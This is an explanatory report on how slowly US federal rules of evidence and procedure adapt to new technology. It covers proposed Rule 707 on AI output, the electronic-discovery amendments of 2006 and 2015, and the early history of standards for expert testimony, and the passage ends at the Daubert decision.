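# How quickly US court rulemaking adapts to new technology, and what that implies for AI

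## Who writes the federal rules of evidence and procedure, and how do they change them?

US federal courts follow national rules on how to conduct a case and what a jury may hear. The five sets of rules cover appeals, bankruptcy, civil cases, criminal cases and evidence. Committees of judges, lawyers and law professors draft them, the Supreme Court issues them, and Congress can block or alter them before they take effect. Many states model their own court rules on the federal ones, according to the federal judiciary's *Overview for the Bench, Bar, and Public*, so the committees' choices also affect state courts.

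Changing a rule takes years. Email, new kinds of scientific expert testimony and, most recently, AI have each raised questions that the existing rules did not clearly cover. Judges settle these questions case by case until a new rule takes effect.

### What the rules do

Rules of procedure govern how a case runs, including who must file what, by when, and what each side owes the other. The Civil Rules, for instance, require a person who sues to set out the claim in a short, plain statement. Rules of evidence govern what the parties may use as proof. Evidence Rule 609 determines when a lawyer may tell the jury about a witness's criminal convictions to suggest that the witness is lying.

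In an imaginary case that illustrates the other terms, a bakery sues a warehouse company, claiming it let the bakery's flour spoil in the heat. The bakery wants to show the jury an email in which a delivery driver complained to the warehouse manager about the temperature, and a log from the building's sensors. Both are on the warehouse company's computers.

The bakery gets them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents and information. Paul Carrington, a Duke law professor who had worked for the civil rules committee from 1985 to 1992, described discovery as the central feature of the system that the first Civil Rules created in 1938 (*Politics and Civil Procedure Rulemaking*, 2010). In his account, discovery let ordinary people and firms investigate businesses that might be harming them, which is why businesses have so often complained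 about its cost.

Once it has the email, the bakery must authenticate it by showing that it is a message from that driver on that date. Evidence Rule 901 sets a low bar, requiring only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the email genuine. Under Rule 902, some items need no live witness to authenticate them, including signed and sealed public records and certain machine records that come with a written certificate.

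The email may still be hearsay. Hearsay is a statement that someone made outside the trial and that a party now offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally keep it out, with many exceptions, because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. The sensor log fits this scheme badly. Furman (2025), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, reasoned that the hearsay rule probably does not reach machine output at all, since its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a machine. (Jesse Furman, a federal trial judge in New York, chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules.)

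The judge decides whether the jury may consider an item at all (its admissibility), and the jury decides how much weight to give it. The judge applies a stricter test to expert testimony than to a document's authenticity, and must find it more likely than not (a "preponderance of the evidence") that the expert's methods are reliable. So if the bakery hired an expert to work out from the log when the flour spoiled, the expert's analysis would have to meet a stricter test than the log's authentication.

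### Where the power to make rules comes from

For most of the country's history there were no national rules of civil procedure. Congress generally told federal courts to follow the practice of the state in which they sat (Marcus, 2021, *Rulemaking's Second Founding*). The Rules Enabling Act of 1934 let the Supreme Court write procedural rules for the federal courts. In June 1935 the Court appointed a drafting committee of prominent lawyers and several law professors, but no judges. The committee produced a complete set of civil rules in about two years. Richard Marcus, who has spent decades drafting civil rules for the judiciary, calls that pace extraordinary by current standards.

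The Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Rules of Courts* (2023), forbids rules that "abridge, enlarge or modify any substantive right". A rule can therefore set how the bakery proves its case, but it cannot make warehouse companies liable for spoiled flour if they otherwise would not be. Within that limit, a rule overrides any conflicting law once it takes effect.

The Evidence Rules came later than the Civil Rules. The Supreme Court approved a set in 1972, but Congress stopped them from taking effect, rewrote parts and enacted its own version as a statute on January 2, 1975. Privileges, the rules that protect confidences such as those between lawyer and client, were among the most disputed parts. A rule that creates, abolishes or changes a privilege still has no force unless Congress approves it by statute. Other changes to the Evidence Rules follow the same steps as changes to the Civil Rules,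 though a separate advisory committee drafts them.

In 1988 Congress amended the Rules Enabling Act and opened the committees' work to the public. Since December 1 of that year the statute has required them to:

- announce each meeting far enough ahead for interested people to attend;
- meet in public, unless a majority votes in open session to close part of a meeting and gives the reason;
- keep minutes and make them available;
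- attach to every proposed rule an explanatory note and a written report that includes any minority views.

Marcus calls the 1988 law a second founding and describes what followed as rulemaking "in the fishbowl", though he judges the law's effects mainly good. Interest groups do watch the committees. The attendance list in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Minutes of the Meeting of May 2, 2025* (2025) includes the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, Lawyers for Civil Justice, and reporters from Reuters and Bloomberg Law. Readers can also usually find in the minutes the particular meeting at which a committee first took up a problem, a use Congress may not have had in mind.

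Courts rely on the explanatory note, or committee note, when they interpret the rule, so members bargain over what it says. At the same May 2025 meeting, the Justice Department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said the draft note had been her department's biggest problem with a proposed change to Rule 609. The change itself added one word to the test for admitting a defendant's past convictions. The department voted for the change after the drafters shortened the note.

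### Who sits on the committees

Each of the five sets of rules has its own advisory committee. Above them is the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, known as the Standing Committee. The Chief Justice appoints the members, who serve without pay for no more than six years, according to U.S. Courts' *Committee Membership Selection*. Most federal judiciary committees consist only of federal judges, but these also include practising lawyers, professors, state supreme court justices and Justice Department officials.

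U.S. Courts' *Rules Committees* (2025), the roster for the year beginning October 2025, lists nine members of the evidence committee: three federal trial judges, a federal appeals judge, a justice of the Indiana Supreme Court, two lawyers in private practice, a federal public defender and a Justice Department official. The Standing Committee had fourteen members, half of them federal judges. All nine evidence committee members are lawyers by profession, and Furman's report acknowledges that the committee's expertise on technology is limited.

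Each committee's reporter, a law professor, does much of the work, researching suggestions, drafting the rules and notes, and summarizing public comments. Daniel Capra of Fordham University is the evidence committee's reporter. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, collects data when a committee asks.

The advisory committees usually meet twice a year, in spring and fall. The Standing Committee meets in January and June, according to the dates in U.S. Courts' *Agenda Books*. Committee members can correspond between meetings, but they mostly wait until the next meeting to vote formally on new rules.

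### From suggestion to rule

Anyone may submit a written suggestion for a change at any time. The reporter analyses the suggestion, and the advisory committee normally discusses it at its next meeting. The committee may take it up, put it off for more information, or turn it down. It may turn down even a good idea that is not important enough to justify amending the federal rules. In May 2025 the evidence committee unanimously dropped a suggestion from a member of the public to add two commas to a hearsay rule.

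If the advisory committee likes an idea, its reporter drafts a rule and a note, and the members vote on whether to seek public comment. The Standing Committee must approve publication. The public then has at least six months to comment, and the advisory committee holds hearings if enough people ask to testify. The six-month minimum comes from the Judicial Conference, the federal judiciary's policymaking body, not from the statute. U.S. Courts' *Procedures Governing the Rulemaking Process* lets the Standing Committee shorten the comment period or cancel the hearings when a change is urgent.

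After the comment period closes, the advisory committee reconsiders the draft. If it makes substantial changes, it should normally publish the rule again for another round of comment. Otherwise it sends the rule back to the Standing Committee, which can approve, modify or reject it, or return it for more study. Approved rules go to the Judicial Conference, a body of 26 judges with the Chief Justice presiding, which normally considers rules at its September session.

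A statute sets the dates for the last two steps. The Supreme Court must send a rule to Congress by May 1 of the year it is to take effect, and the rule cannot take effect before December 1 of that year unless a law provides otherwise. If Congress does nothing, the rule takes effect, but Congress sometimes intervenes. In September 1994 it rewrote a pending amendment to Evidence Rule 412, which restricts evidence about the sexual history of victims in sexual misconduct cases, and let the rewritten version take effect that December.

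Proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The table compares the usual dates for a new rule with those for Rule 707. Its dates after February 2026 are when each step would have happened if every body had approved it.

| Step | Usual timing | Proposed Rule 707 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee votes to publish | Spring or fall meeting | May 2, 2025 |
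| Standing Committee approves publication | January or June | June 10, 2025 |
| Public comment opens | August | August 15, 2025 |
| Public comment closes | February | February 16, 2026 |
| Advisory committee gives final approval | Spring meeting | May 2026 |
| Standing Committee gives final approval | June | June 2026 |
| Judicial Conference approves | September | September 2026 |
| Supreme Court sends the rule to Congress | By May 1 | By May 1, 2027 |
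| Rule takes effect | December 1 | December 1, 2027 |

The schedule allowed 31 months from the first vote to the projected date of December 1, 2027, assuming no setback at any stage. U.S. Courts listed that date with a warning that rules can be delayed or dropped. The Standing Committee delayed this one in June 2026 by sending it back for further study, according to a timeline by the law firm Proskauer.

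About 18 of the 31 months would have come after the Standing Committee's final vote, when the drafting was over. Seven of those months are the statutory wait in Congress, which the judiciary cannot shorten. The rest is mostly the gap between the Judicial Conference's September session and the May 1 deadline. The Supreme Court could act sooner within that gap, but the rule would still take effect on the same December 1. For the same reason, a shorter comment period saves time only if it gets a rule into an earlier year's cycle.

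Drafts usually come out in August, so a committee that is not ready by its spring meeting generally has to wait another year. The evidence committee considered this schedule in May 2025, when it discussed whether records of Native American tribes should count as self-authenticating under Rule 902. Members wanted to hear from the tribes first. The Justice Department hoped for a vote that fall, but Capra proposed spring 2026 because a fall vote would not have led to earlier publication. The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026), published that August, includes a change to Rule 902. Comments on the package are due by February 15, 2027, so on the usual calendar the amendments could take effect on December 1, 2028, at the earliest.

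The judiciary estimates that a suggestion usually takes two to three years to become a rule. Two years is hard to reconcile with this calendar. Even a suggestion that arrived just before a spring meeting and won approval there would need about 31 months, unless the Standing Committee sped it up. Three years is realistic only for a proposal that needs very little study.

### Ways to measure the delay

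How slow the process looks depends on when the clock starts. The end point is the same each time, the date on which a rule takes effect, but there are four reasonable places to begin:

- **Wide use:** when the technology becomes common outside the courts.
- **First disputes:** when parties begin to argue about it in court.
- **Notice:** when a committee first discusses the problem on the record.
- **Publication:** when a draft rule goes out for public comment.

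Had Rule 707 met its original target of December 2027, it would have taken a little over 27 months from publication, and between four and five and a half years from when the committee first took notice of AI. The second figure is a range because the starting date is uncertain. According to the May 2025 minutes, AI had been on the committee's agenda since 2023, but Furman's report, written two weeks later, refers to three years of research, which suggests 2022.

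The start of wide use is even harder to date, because the draft covered machine-generated evidence in general, and the software that produces it is much older than ChatGPT. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gives five years, but Shapiro told the committee that people often do not realize their phones rely on machine learning.

Little time had passed since the first disputes when the committee voted to publish the rule. At the May 2025 meeting, Furman said he had not yet seen such evidence in his courtroom without an accompanying expert, although he expected to soon. Another member had never seen any machine output admitted without a witness. A critic who called the committee slow and a member who called the rule premature could both cite accurate dates, because they were counting from different starting points.

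Two other recent evidence proposals, neither about technology, are useful for comparison. One is the change to Rule 609. The other would amend Rule 801(d)(1)(A) to let juries treat a witness's earlier contradictory statements as proof of what happened, not only as a reason to doubt the witness.

| Proposal | On the committee's agenda | Published | Projected effective date | Time from notice | Time from publication |
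|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 801(d)(1)(A), earlier statements | By 2018 | August 2024 | December 1, 2026 | 8 years or more | About 27 months |
| Rule 609, past convictions | 2018 | August 2025 | December 1, 2027 | 9 years or more | About 27 months |
| Rule 707, machine-generated evidence | 2022 or 2023 | August 2025 | December 1, 2027 (before its return for study) | 4 to 5½ years | About 27 months |

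Time from publication is the same in every row because it mostly reflects the calendar. It depends little on how urgent the problem is or how contested the rule is. (The Rule 801 change drew eight public comments, most of them favourable.) The proposals differ in how many years they took before publication, while a committee decided whether there was a problem to solve and what to do about it. The AI proposal moved through that stage faster than either of the others.

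Time from notice is therefore the better test of the committees, but it gives a committee that spots a problem early a worse score than one that ignores the problem for a decade and then acts in three years. For people whose cases depend on the missing rule, the years since disputes began matter more. The notice date can also depend on how far back one looks. Before 1975, the drafters of the original Evidence Rules had already proposed the change in the Rule 801 amendment, so by the longest count it took half a century.

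All four measures also leave out proposals that never become rules. A proposal to add tribes to Rule 902 first came before the evidence committee more than a decade before 2025, and the committee took no action then. If nobody had raised it again, it would have no effective date and would not be counted in any average. Averages that include only finished rules make the process look quicker than it is, although a committee that declines to act may have concluded that the existing rules work.

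## How long did the discovery rules take to deal with electronic information?

The civil rules committee first heard in 1996 that lawyers were struggling with the discovery of computer files. Its rules on the subject took effect ten years later, on December 1, 2006. One of those rules, on data that computer systems routinely delete, did so little good that the committee replaced it in 2015.

### How computer files differ from paper

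The Civil Rules had mentioned computers since 1970, when the rulemakers added "data compilations" to Rule 34, the rule on producing documents. At the time only the largest banks, insurers, universities and government agencies had computers, and the committee assumed that the other side would get a printout. Withers (2006), in *Electronically Stored Information*, called the 1970 wording "inadvertently visionary", though it did little to change lawyers' habit of treating discovery as an exchange of physical objects. (Kenneth Withers had helped the committee with electronic discovery while on the Federal Judicial Center's staff, and parts of his account are a memoir.)

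Electronically stored information (ESI), the term the committee eventually chose, causes trouble in lawsuits partly because there is so much of it. By 2005, a large organization's network could receive 250 to 300 million emails a month, according to the Standing Committee's report to the Judicial Conference that year. Much of this volume is duplication, because an email leaves copies on the sender's and recipient's computers, the servers in between and the backup tapes of each.

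ESI also changes constantly. Opening a file alters the computer's record of when someone last opened it, and merely turning a computer on can overwrite data. Many systems purge old emails and reuse backup tapes on a schedule, without anyone deciding to destroy a particular item. Stopping the schedule is expensive. The Standing Committee described a company that reuses hundreds of tapes every two or three weeks, where even a short pause could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Yet deliberate deletion often fails, because the delete key usually just removes a file from the computer's list of active files and leaves the contents recoverable.

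Computers also keep metadata, which is information about a file, such as who created it and when. Metadata does not appear on paper, so in the imaginary bakery case, a printout of the driver's email would not show when the warehouse manager opened it. Withers recalled that one committee member, an experienced business litigator, was shocked to learn that lawyers were requesting and getting metadata.

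### From complaint to rule

In 1996 the committee began a general review of discovery, without technology particularly in mind, and invited experienced lawyers to describe what was going wrong. Marcus (2008), the committee's special reporter on discovery, recalled in *E-Discovery beyond the Federal Rules* that many of them said the committee was working on old problems and the real issue was email. Marcus dates these conversations to early 1997, slightly later than the Standing Committee does.

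The committee nevertheless left electronic information out of the discovery amendments that took effect in 2000. The lawyers who complained offered few specific remedies, and some of their ideas, such as exempting email from discovery, look odd now. Others wanted an exact procedure, perhaps even an official endorsement of a particular computer program. Marcus objected that rule changes take years, so there was no reason to expect that a program suited to 2000 would still be the right one when the rule took effect.

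In October 1999, after finishing its work on the earlier amendments, the committee began serious work on electronic discovery. It held two small conferences in 2000, at Hastings College of Law in San Francisco in March and at Brooklyn Law School in October. Each had about a dozen speakers, including technologists, lawyers and judges. At Brooklyn the committee presented a list of possible rule changes that closely resembled the ones it adopted six years later. Marcus summed up the participants' advice as "Back off," because they did not think the problems were acute enough to need rules yet.

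The committee had worked out much of its eventual approach to electronic discovery by late 2000, and it spent much of the remaining time finding out whether the legal profession wanted it. A Federal Judicial Center study begun in 2001 gave the committee little reason to hurry. Researchers questioned magistrate judges, who handle many discovery disputes, and reviewed case files. They found that disputes over electronic discovery were infrequent but widespread, and that judges were resolving them under the existing rules. In September 2002 the committee wrote to about 250 knowledgeable lawyers to ask whether it should act, and about a dozen replied.

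The question was still open in February 2004, when the committee held a larger conference at Fordham Law School in New York. Lee Rosenthal, the Texas federal judge who chaired the committee, told the audience, "We don't know how well the Rules are doing" (Advisory Committee on Civil Rules, transcript of the *Conference on Electronic Discovery*, 2004). Myles Lynk, who chaired the subcommittee on discovery, warned that any rule begun that year would still be many years from adoption.

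*Rulemaking and E-Discovery* (Black, Heckman and colleagues, 2004) records a debate at the same conference over whether to amend the rules at all. Allen Black, a Philadelphia lawyer, found it embarrassing that the country's leading procedural rules barely acknowledged computers. Carol Heckman, a former magistrate judge, saw no point in just updating the definition of a document, since lawyers already wrote their requests to include electronic data. Black had agreed until he heard about a survey in which 65% of companies left electronic information out of their instructions to preserve evidence for a lawsuit. Several speakers warned against naming particular technologies in the rules. Rule 34 still referred to "phonorecords", and one consultant expected backup tapes to be gone within five years.

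After the Fordham conference, the committee moved quickly. It published a draft in August 2004, heard 74 witnesses at three hearings and received about 250 written comments. The Judicial Conference approved the rules in September 2005, and they took effect on the usual December date in 2006.

| Starting point | Date | Time until December 1, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 34 first covers computer data | 1970 | 36 years |
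| Early appeals court decision on producing computer data | 1982 | 24 years |
| Committee first hears of the problem | 1996 | 10 years |
| Committee begins intensive work | 2000 | 6 to 7 years |
| Draft published | August 2004 | About 28 months |

The first figure, from Rosenthal's *A Few Thoughts on Electronic Discovery After December 1, 2006* (2006), measures how long the text of the rules did not reflect changes in computing. It overstates the delay, since hardly any litigant in 1970 had electronic records worth fighting over. The 1982 case, which Withers cites, is a better guide to when disputes began. In it, the federal appeals court for the western states refused to order a party to hand over computerized data when it had already produced the information on paper. The time from publication, about 28 months, is almost the same as for the recent evidence proposals.

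### What judges did in the meantime

Judges already had the power to limit discovery when its cost outweighed its likely benefit, but they disagreed about how to use it. The most expensive disputes concerned old emails on backup tapes, which companies keep to restore a whole system after a disaster. Finding one person's messages on the tapes can require restoring everything.

The best-known decisions came from *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a sex discrimination suit against a bank in New York. UBS had produced about 100 pages of emails, but Laura Zubulake had evidence that more existed, probably on backup tapes and optical disks. UBS estimated that retrieving them would cost $175,000, excluding its lawyers' review. In 2003 Judge Shira Scheindlin ruled that a party must pay to produce data it can readily access, as it must for paper. If data are not reasonably accessible, a court may consider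 making the requesting party share the cost, after weighing seven factors. Scheindlin gave most weight to how closely the request targeted relevant material and whether the information was available elsewhere.

A year later Scheindlin dealt with emails that UBS employees had deleted although the company's lawyers had told them not to. One employee had told the lawyers that her messages were "archived". The lawyers thought this meant the messages were on the bank's central system, but the employee had only moved them to a folder on her own computer, and they were later destroyed. Scheindlin ruled that lawyers must check that their clients actually preserve evidence. She also ordered an adverse-inference instruction, which tells jurors they may assume that the missing material would have hurt the party that lost it.

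Other judges were free to disagree, because one trial judge's decision does not bind another. A different New York judge had used an eight-factor test for sharing costs in 2002. In 2004 a judge in Illinois considered both tests, wrote a third, and made the plaintiffs pay 75% of a $249,000 search. A company's share of the cost of searching its tapes could therefore depend on which judge heard the case.

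Local rules also varied. Federal courts in Arkansas and Wyoming required lawyers to discuss electronic records before discovery began. New Jersey's federal court also required them to investigate their clients' computer systems, and the courts in Delaware and Kansas issued detailed guidelines. Texas had put a provision on electronic discovery in its state rules before the federal committee published anything. The federal committee learned from these experiments, but the Standing Committee also cited the growing variation as a reason for a national rule.

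The Sedona Conference, a nonprofit group of lawyers, judges and technical experts, also published recommended practices, the Sedona Principles, in 2003. They have no legal force, but judges use them. Withers, who had joined the group by 2006, describes a case from that year in which a plaintiff refused to agree on search terms for finding relevant emails. Relying partly on the Principles, the judge decided that search terms were appropriate and ordered the defendant to use them. Keyword searching spread without a rule that named it, as did computer-assisted document review later.

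The wait had some benefit, because it let the civil rules committee build one of its main provisions on the distinction Scheindlin drew in *Zubulake*, which it could not have done in 2000. Scheindlin was a member of the committee from 1998 to 2005, according to the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' *Agenda* (2005). Rosenthal noted that courts had been applying the new rules ever since the committee proposed them, so the delay was also shorter in practice than the official dates suggest.

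### What the 2006 rules changed

The amendments made ESI a separate category from documents under Rule 34 and avoided naming any device. Most of the other changes set procedures for handling disputes.

Lawyers on both sides already had to meet early in a case to plan discovery. Rule 26(f) now required them to discuss how to preserve evidence, what form electronic material should take, and what to do if one side accidentally handed over privileged messages. Under Rule 16, the judge could then include the results in the scheduling order. Almost every study and round of comments since 1999 had pointed to early discussion as the cheapest remedy, and this part of the package drew little opposition.

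The side asking for information could specify the form it wanted the files in, and the other side could object. If the request didn't specify a form, the producing party could hand over the files as it ordinarily kept them or in another reasonably usable form, and it had to do so only once. The bakery could ask for the warehouse's sensor log as a spreadsheet to avoid receiving thousands of printed pages.

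A more controversial provision, Rule 26(b)(2)(B), dealt with sources that are "not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or cost", such as some backup tapes and obsolete systems. It works in stages:

1. The responding party identifies the sources it has not searched.
2. If the other side asks the court to order a search, the responding party must prove that the burden or cost is undue.
3. The judge may order the search anyway for good cause, and may attach conditions such as sharing the cost.

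Critics objected that this narrowed discovery. Supporters answered that companies already left such sources unsearched, often without telling anyone, and would now at least have to disclose them.

The amendments also let a party that accidentally produced a privileged document demand that the other side return, set aside or destroy it while the judge decided the privilege claim. They did not settle whether the mistake forfeited the privilege, a question Evidence Rule 502 later addressed.

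The last main provision was Rule 37(f), soon renumbered Rule 37(e). Absent exceptional circumstances, it barred courts from sanctioning parties under the Civil Rules for ESI lost through the "routine, good-faith operation of an electronic information system".

### Did lawyers behave differently after 2006?

The best evidence comes from a 2009 Federal Judicial Center survey of lawyers whose civil cases had ended in the last quarter of 2008. About a third of the cases began before the new rules took effect and two thirds afterward, which made a comparison possible. Lee (2010), in *The Effectiveness of the 2006 Rules Amendments*, reported how often lawyers discussed electronic discovery at the planning conference in cases where someone had requested ESI:

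| Lawyers answering | Cases filed before December 1, 2006 | Cases filed after |
|---|---|---|
| For plaintiffs | 46.6% | 54.9% |
| For defendants | 41.7% | 53.8% |

Emery Lee, a senior researcher at the Center, described the increase as real but not dramatically large. Nearly half the lawyers in these cases still did not have a conversation the rules required. One plaintiffs' lawyer told the Center's researchers that he had never met an attorney who wanted to discuss electronic issues at the conference.

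The rules may not have caused even the modest increase, because lawyers were becoming more familiar with email anyway. The two groups of cases also differ in length. Cases filed before December 2006 that were still open in late 2008 had lasted at least 22 months, while those filed later had lasted at most 25. If long cases tend to involve more electronic evidence, the survey could understate the change.

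It is also unclear whether early discussion prevented disputes. Among plaintiffs' lawyers, 31.3% of those who had discussed ESI early later reported a dispute about it, compared with 21% of those who had not. Among defendants' lawyers, the figures were 29.7% and 9.9%. Lee thought early discussion might make disputes more likely, but also that lawyers might raise the subject when they already expect trouble. In surveys of companies by the law firm Fulbright & Jaworski, the share with an electronic discovery matter that reached a judge or other tribunal was 58% in 2006, 56% in 2007 (the first full year under the new rules) and about a third in 2008. The firm did not ask what caused the drop in 2008.

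Lawyers' opinions of the amendments depended on whom they represented. In a survey of the American Bar Association's litigation section, 45.7% of defense lawyers said the amendments did not provide for efficient, cost-effective discovery of ESI. Only 6.4% said they did so most of the time, compared with 33.3% of plaintiffs' lawyers. Defendants had hoped for lower costs, but many did not see any reduction.

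### Why the protection for lost data failed

Rule 37(e) was weak partly because of how it was drafted. The Standing Committee had explained in 2005 that good faith might require a party to suspend routine deletion once it had a duty to preserve evidence, so a company that ignored this duty could lose the rule's protection. A company with no such duty had little reason to fear sanctions anyway, which left little for the rule to protect. The rule also covered only sanctions "under these rules", although judges can also punish the destruction of evidence under their inherent authority. Thomas Wells, an Alabama lawyer on the Fordham panel, had doubted in 2004 that any of the drafts he had seen would create much of a safe harbor.

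The rule also did not settle how much fault justified a severe penalty. Some federal appeals courts allowed an adverse-inference instruction when a party lost ESI through negligence, while others required bad faith. A company that operated nationally had to plan for the strictest court. Judge David Campbell, by then the committee's chair, wrote in a memorandum to the Standing Committee that businesses were keeping far more than they needed, and that many reported spending millions of dollars to preserve data for lawsuits that might never come (Campbell (2014), in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*). The committee found these accounts credible, but they came from organizations that stood to gain from a more lenient rule. Rosenthal, who had led the 2006 project, shared this concern as a trial judge and warned that frequent accusations of destroying evidence could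 lead people to base decisions about what to keep on fear (Rosenthal, in *Memorandum and Opinion*).

The replacement began in May 2010 at a Duke Law School conference of about 200 judges, lawyers and academics. A panel on electronic discovery unanimously recommended a new rule on preserving evidence. The committee gave the job to its discovery subcommittee and asked the Federal Judicial Center to search court dockets in 19 districts for motions accusing a party of destroying evidence (Lee 2011, *Motions for Sanctions Based Upon Spoliation of Evidence in Civil Cases*).

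The subcommittee first tried to write a rule that many companies wanted, specifying when the duty to preserve begins, what it covers and how long it lasts. It gave up after about two years because detailed instructions could not fit every kind of federal case and general ones would not help anyone. It chose instead to regulate what a judge may do after a party loses data. The draft in *Excerpts from Report of the Civil Rules Advisory Committee* (2013) set out remedies and sanctions, and listed factors for judging whether a party should have kept the data and whether it had acted willfully or in bad faith.

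The Standing Committee approved publication in January 2013 but raised several points for the advisory committee to consider. It approved a substantially revised version that June. The draft came out in August as part of a larger package on civil procedure, which drew more than 2,300 written comments and more than 120 witnesses.

Much of the opposition concerned other parts of the package. The committee withdrew a plan to cut the usual limit on depositions from ten per side to five. It kept a change that made proportionality part of the definition of what a party can discover, so that a request must suit the needs of the case, given factors such as the amount at stake and the cost. Opponents cited the 2009 Federal Judicial Center survey, in which more than half the lawyers thought their discovery costs were right for what was at stake, while the committee cited the quarter who thought the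 costs too high (Campbell (2014), in *Report of Advisory Committee on Civil Rules*). Most of the proportionality factors had been in the rules since 1983. Committees tried to strengthen them in 1993 and 2000, but Campbell acknowledged that these earlier amendments had not had the desired effect.

The committee rewrote Rule 37(e) extensively in response to the comments. Another round of comment would have delayed the rule further, and the committee did not publish the new text for one. Campbell maintained that the core of the published version remained. Both committees approved the package unanimously in spring 2014. It took effect on December 1, 2015, five years and seven months after the Duke conference and about 19 years after lawyers first complained to the committee about electronic discovery.

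### How Rule 37(e) works now

The present rule applies only to electronically stored information. The committee had heard few complaints about the older case law on physical evidence and left it alone, though some critics saw no principled reason to treat a deleted email differently from a shredded letter. The duty to preserve information comes from existing case law, not the rule itself, and requires a party to keep relevant information once it reasonably expects a lawsuit.

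A judge can act only if the party had a duty to preserve the electronically stored information, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and lost something that further discovery cannot restore or replace. *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (Federal Judicial Center, 2015) summarizes these as the threshold findings. The judge's options then depend on the harm and on the party's intent.

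In the bakery case, suppose the warehouse manager quits on March 1. The company's system automatically deletes a former employee's mailbox after 30 days, so the driver's complaint disappears on March 31. The bakery had written on March 10 to announce that it would sue. The judge would ask:

1. **Did the company have a duty to keep the mailbox?** Yes, from March 10 at the latest. If the letter had arrived in April, the company would probably face no sanctions, unless the spoiled flour had already made a lawsuit likely.
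2. **Did it take reasonable steps?** No, because it had three weeks to stop the deletion and did nothing. If it had promptly copied the mailbox and the storage equipment had then failed, the answer could be yes, and the inquiry would end.
3. **Can the bakery get the information elsewhere?** The driver may still have the email, and a backup may hold the rest. If so, the rule provides no remedy. The manager's messages to colleagues about the heat may be harder to replace.
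4. **Did the loss harm the bakery's case?** If it did, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The judge might let the bakery tell the jury about the deleted mailbox, or stop the company from arguing that nobody complained.
5. **Did the company intend to deprive the bakery of the evidence?** If an executive read the letter and told staff to let the deletion go ahead, the judge may instruct jurors to presume that the messages were unfavorable, or even enter judgment for the bakery. Carelessness does not justify these penalties, however serious it is.

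Intent is often hard to prove. *Rule 37(e)*, an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, suggests one kind of evidence. If a separate law required the warehouse to keep such messages, and the company knew about the law and usually complied, a judge might infer that this loss was deliberate.

The fifth question is the biggest change from the law in the stricter courts. In a 2004 New York case that Withers describes, the defendants took no steps to save their emails until five months after MasterCard sued them. The judge found gross negligence but no bad faith, and still ordered an adverse-inference instruction. A federal judge could not give that instruction on those findings under the present rule. The test also applies to other ESI, including an AI agent's logs.

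The drafters mainly wanted courts to treat lost data consistently. A second *Judicature* article, *Amended Rule 37(e)*, notes that the rule also stops judges from using their inherent authority or state law to get around its limits, which closes a gap in the 2006 version. The rule's effect on practice is harder to measure, and there are no before-and-after figures like those for the 2006 planning conferences. A count of sanctions would show whether judges had become more lenient, but not whether companies had stopped hoarding data, the expense businesses had complained about.

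## How long did it take to set a standard for expert testimony?

The Supreme Court set a standard for expert testimony before the rulemakers did, unlike in electronic discovery, where the civil rules committee wrote the national standards using some ideas from trial judges. In 1993 the Court told judges to keep unreliable experts away from juries. The rulemakers added that requirement to Evidence Rule 702 in 2000, but they did not specify how sure a judge must be until December 2023. In the meantime, some courts kept using older, looser tests.

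### A lie detector and the general acceptance test

In 1922 James Alphonso Frye stood trial in Washington, D.C., for murdering a doctor. He had confessed and then withdrawn the confession. His lawyers called William Moulton Marston, a psychologist who believed that lying raises a person's blood pressure. Marston had tested Frye in jail and concluded that he was innocent. The trial judge refused to let the jury hear this, and the jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder. (Marston later created the comic-book character Wonder Woman, who carries a Golden Lasso of Truth.)

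In December 1923, the D.C. Circuit upheld the judge's decision in *Frye v. United States*. It ruled that expert testimony must rest on something that has "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and it found that the blood pressure test had not gained that acceptance. The court had good reason for caution. *Frye's Backstory* (2014), an article in a psychiatry journal, reports that around the time of the trial John Larson, another lie-detection pioneer, wrote to Marston about people who had lied without any appreciable change in blood pressure.

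The Frye test spared judges from evaluating the science themselves, but whether a technique counted as generally accepted could depend on whom they asked. The National Academies noted in an account of the case law that courts sometimes relied on the expert's own testimony on that question. Until the mid-1980s, federal courts used the test mainly for forensic evidence in criminal cases, and otherwise almost any qualified expert could testify (Bernstein and Lasker, *Defending Daubert*, 2015). David Bernstein, a law professor at George Mason University, and Eric Lasker, a partner in a law firm that defends companies, both wanted stricter screening of experts.

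The Evidence Rules that Congress enacted in 1975 did not mention Frye. Rule 702 let a qualified expert testify if specialized knowledge would "assist the trier of fact", meaning the jury, or the judge in a trial without one. The drafters did not address whether the expert's technique had to be generally accepted, or even reliable. There was no committee to clear this up, because the judiciary disbanded its evidence committee in 1975 and did not revive it until the early 1990s. In *The Federal Rules of Evidence After Sixteen Years* (1992), the law professor Orenstein and the federal appeals judge Becker argued that the rules needed a committee.

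The gap mattered more once people began suing companies over illnesses and birth defects that they blamed on drugs and chemicals. These suits often depended entirely on an expert's opinion about the cause. In 1986 a federal appeals court upheld an award of about $5 million to a plaintiff who blamed a common spermicide for birth defects, and *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *The New York Times* both published criticism of how courts were handling science. Some federal courts started applying Frye to such cases. Others devised their own reliability test, and others continued to admit nearly all expert testimony and left the jury to weigh it.

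### The draft that the Supreme Court overtook

There was no evidence committee in August 1991, so the civil rules committee proposed a draft of Rule 702 that would have admitted expert testimony only if it was "reasonably reliable" and would "substantially assist" the jury. Jack Weinstein, a federal trial judge in Brooklyn and co-author of a leading treatise on evidence, published an article arguing that the existing rule was sound and needed no amendment.

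The committee approved the draft in April 1992 as part of a package covering more than two dozen rules. Members were unanimous on every rule except Rule 702, according to a Judicial Conference report (1992). The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' *Minutes* (1992) record that in June the Standing Committee sent most of the package forward but held Rule 702 for the new evidence committee to review. Chief Justice William Rehnquist did not appoint that committee until early 1993. The Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* on June 28, 1993, before the new committee had produced anything.

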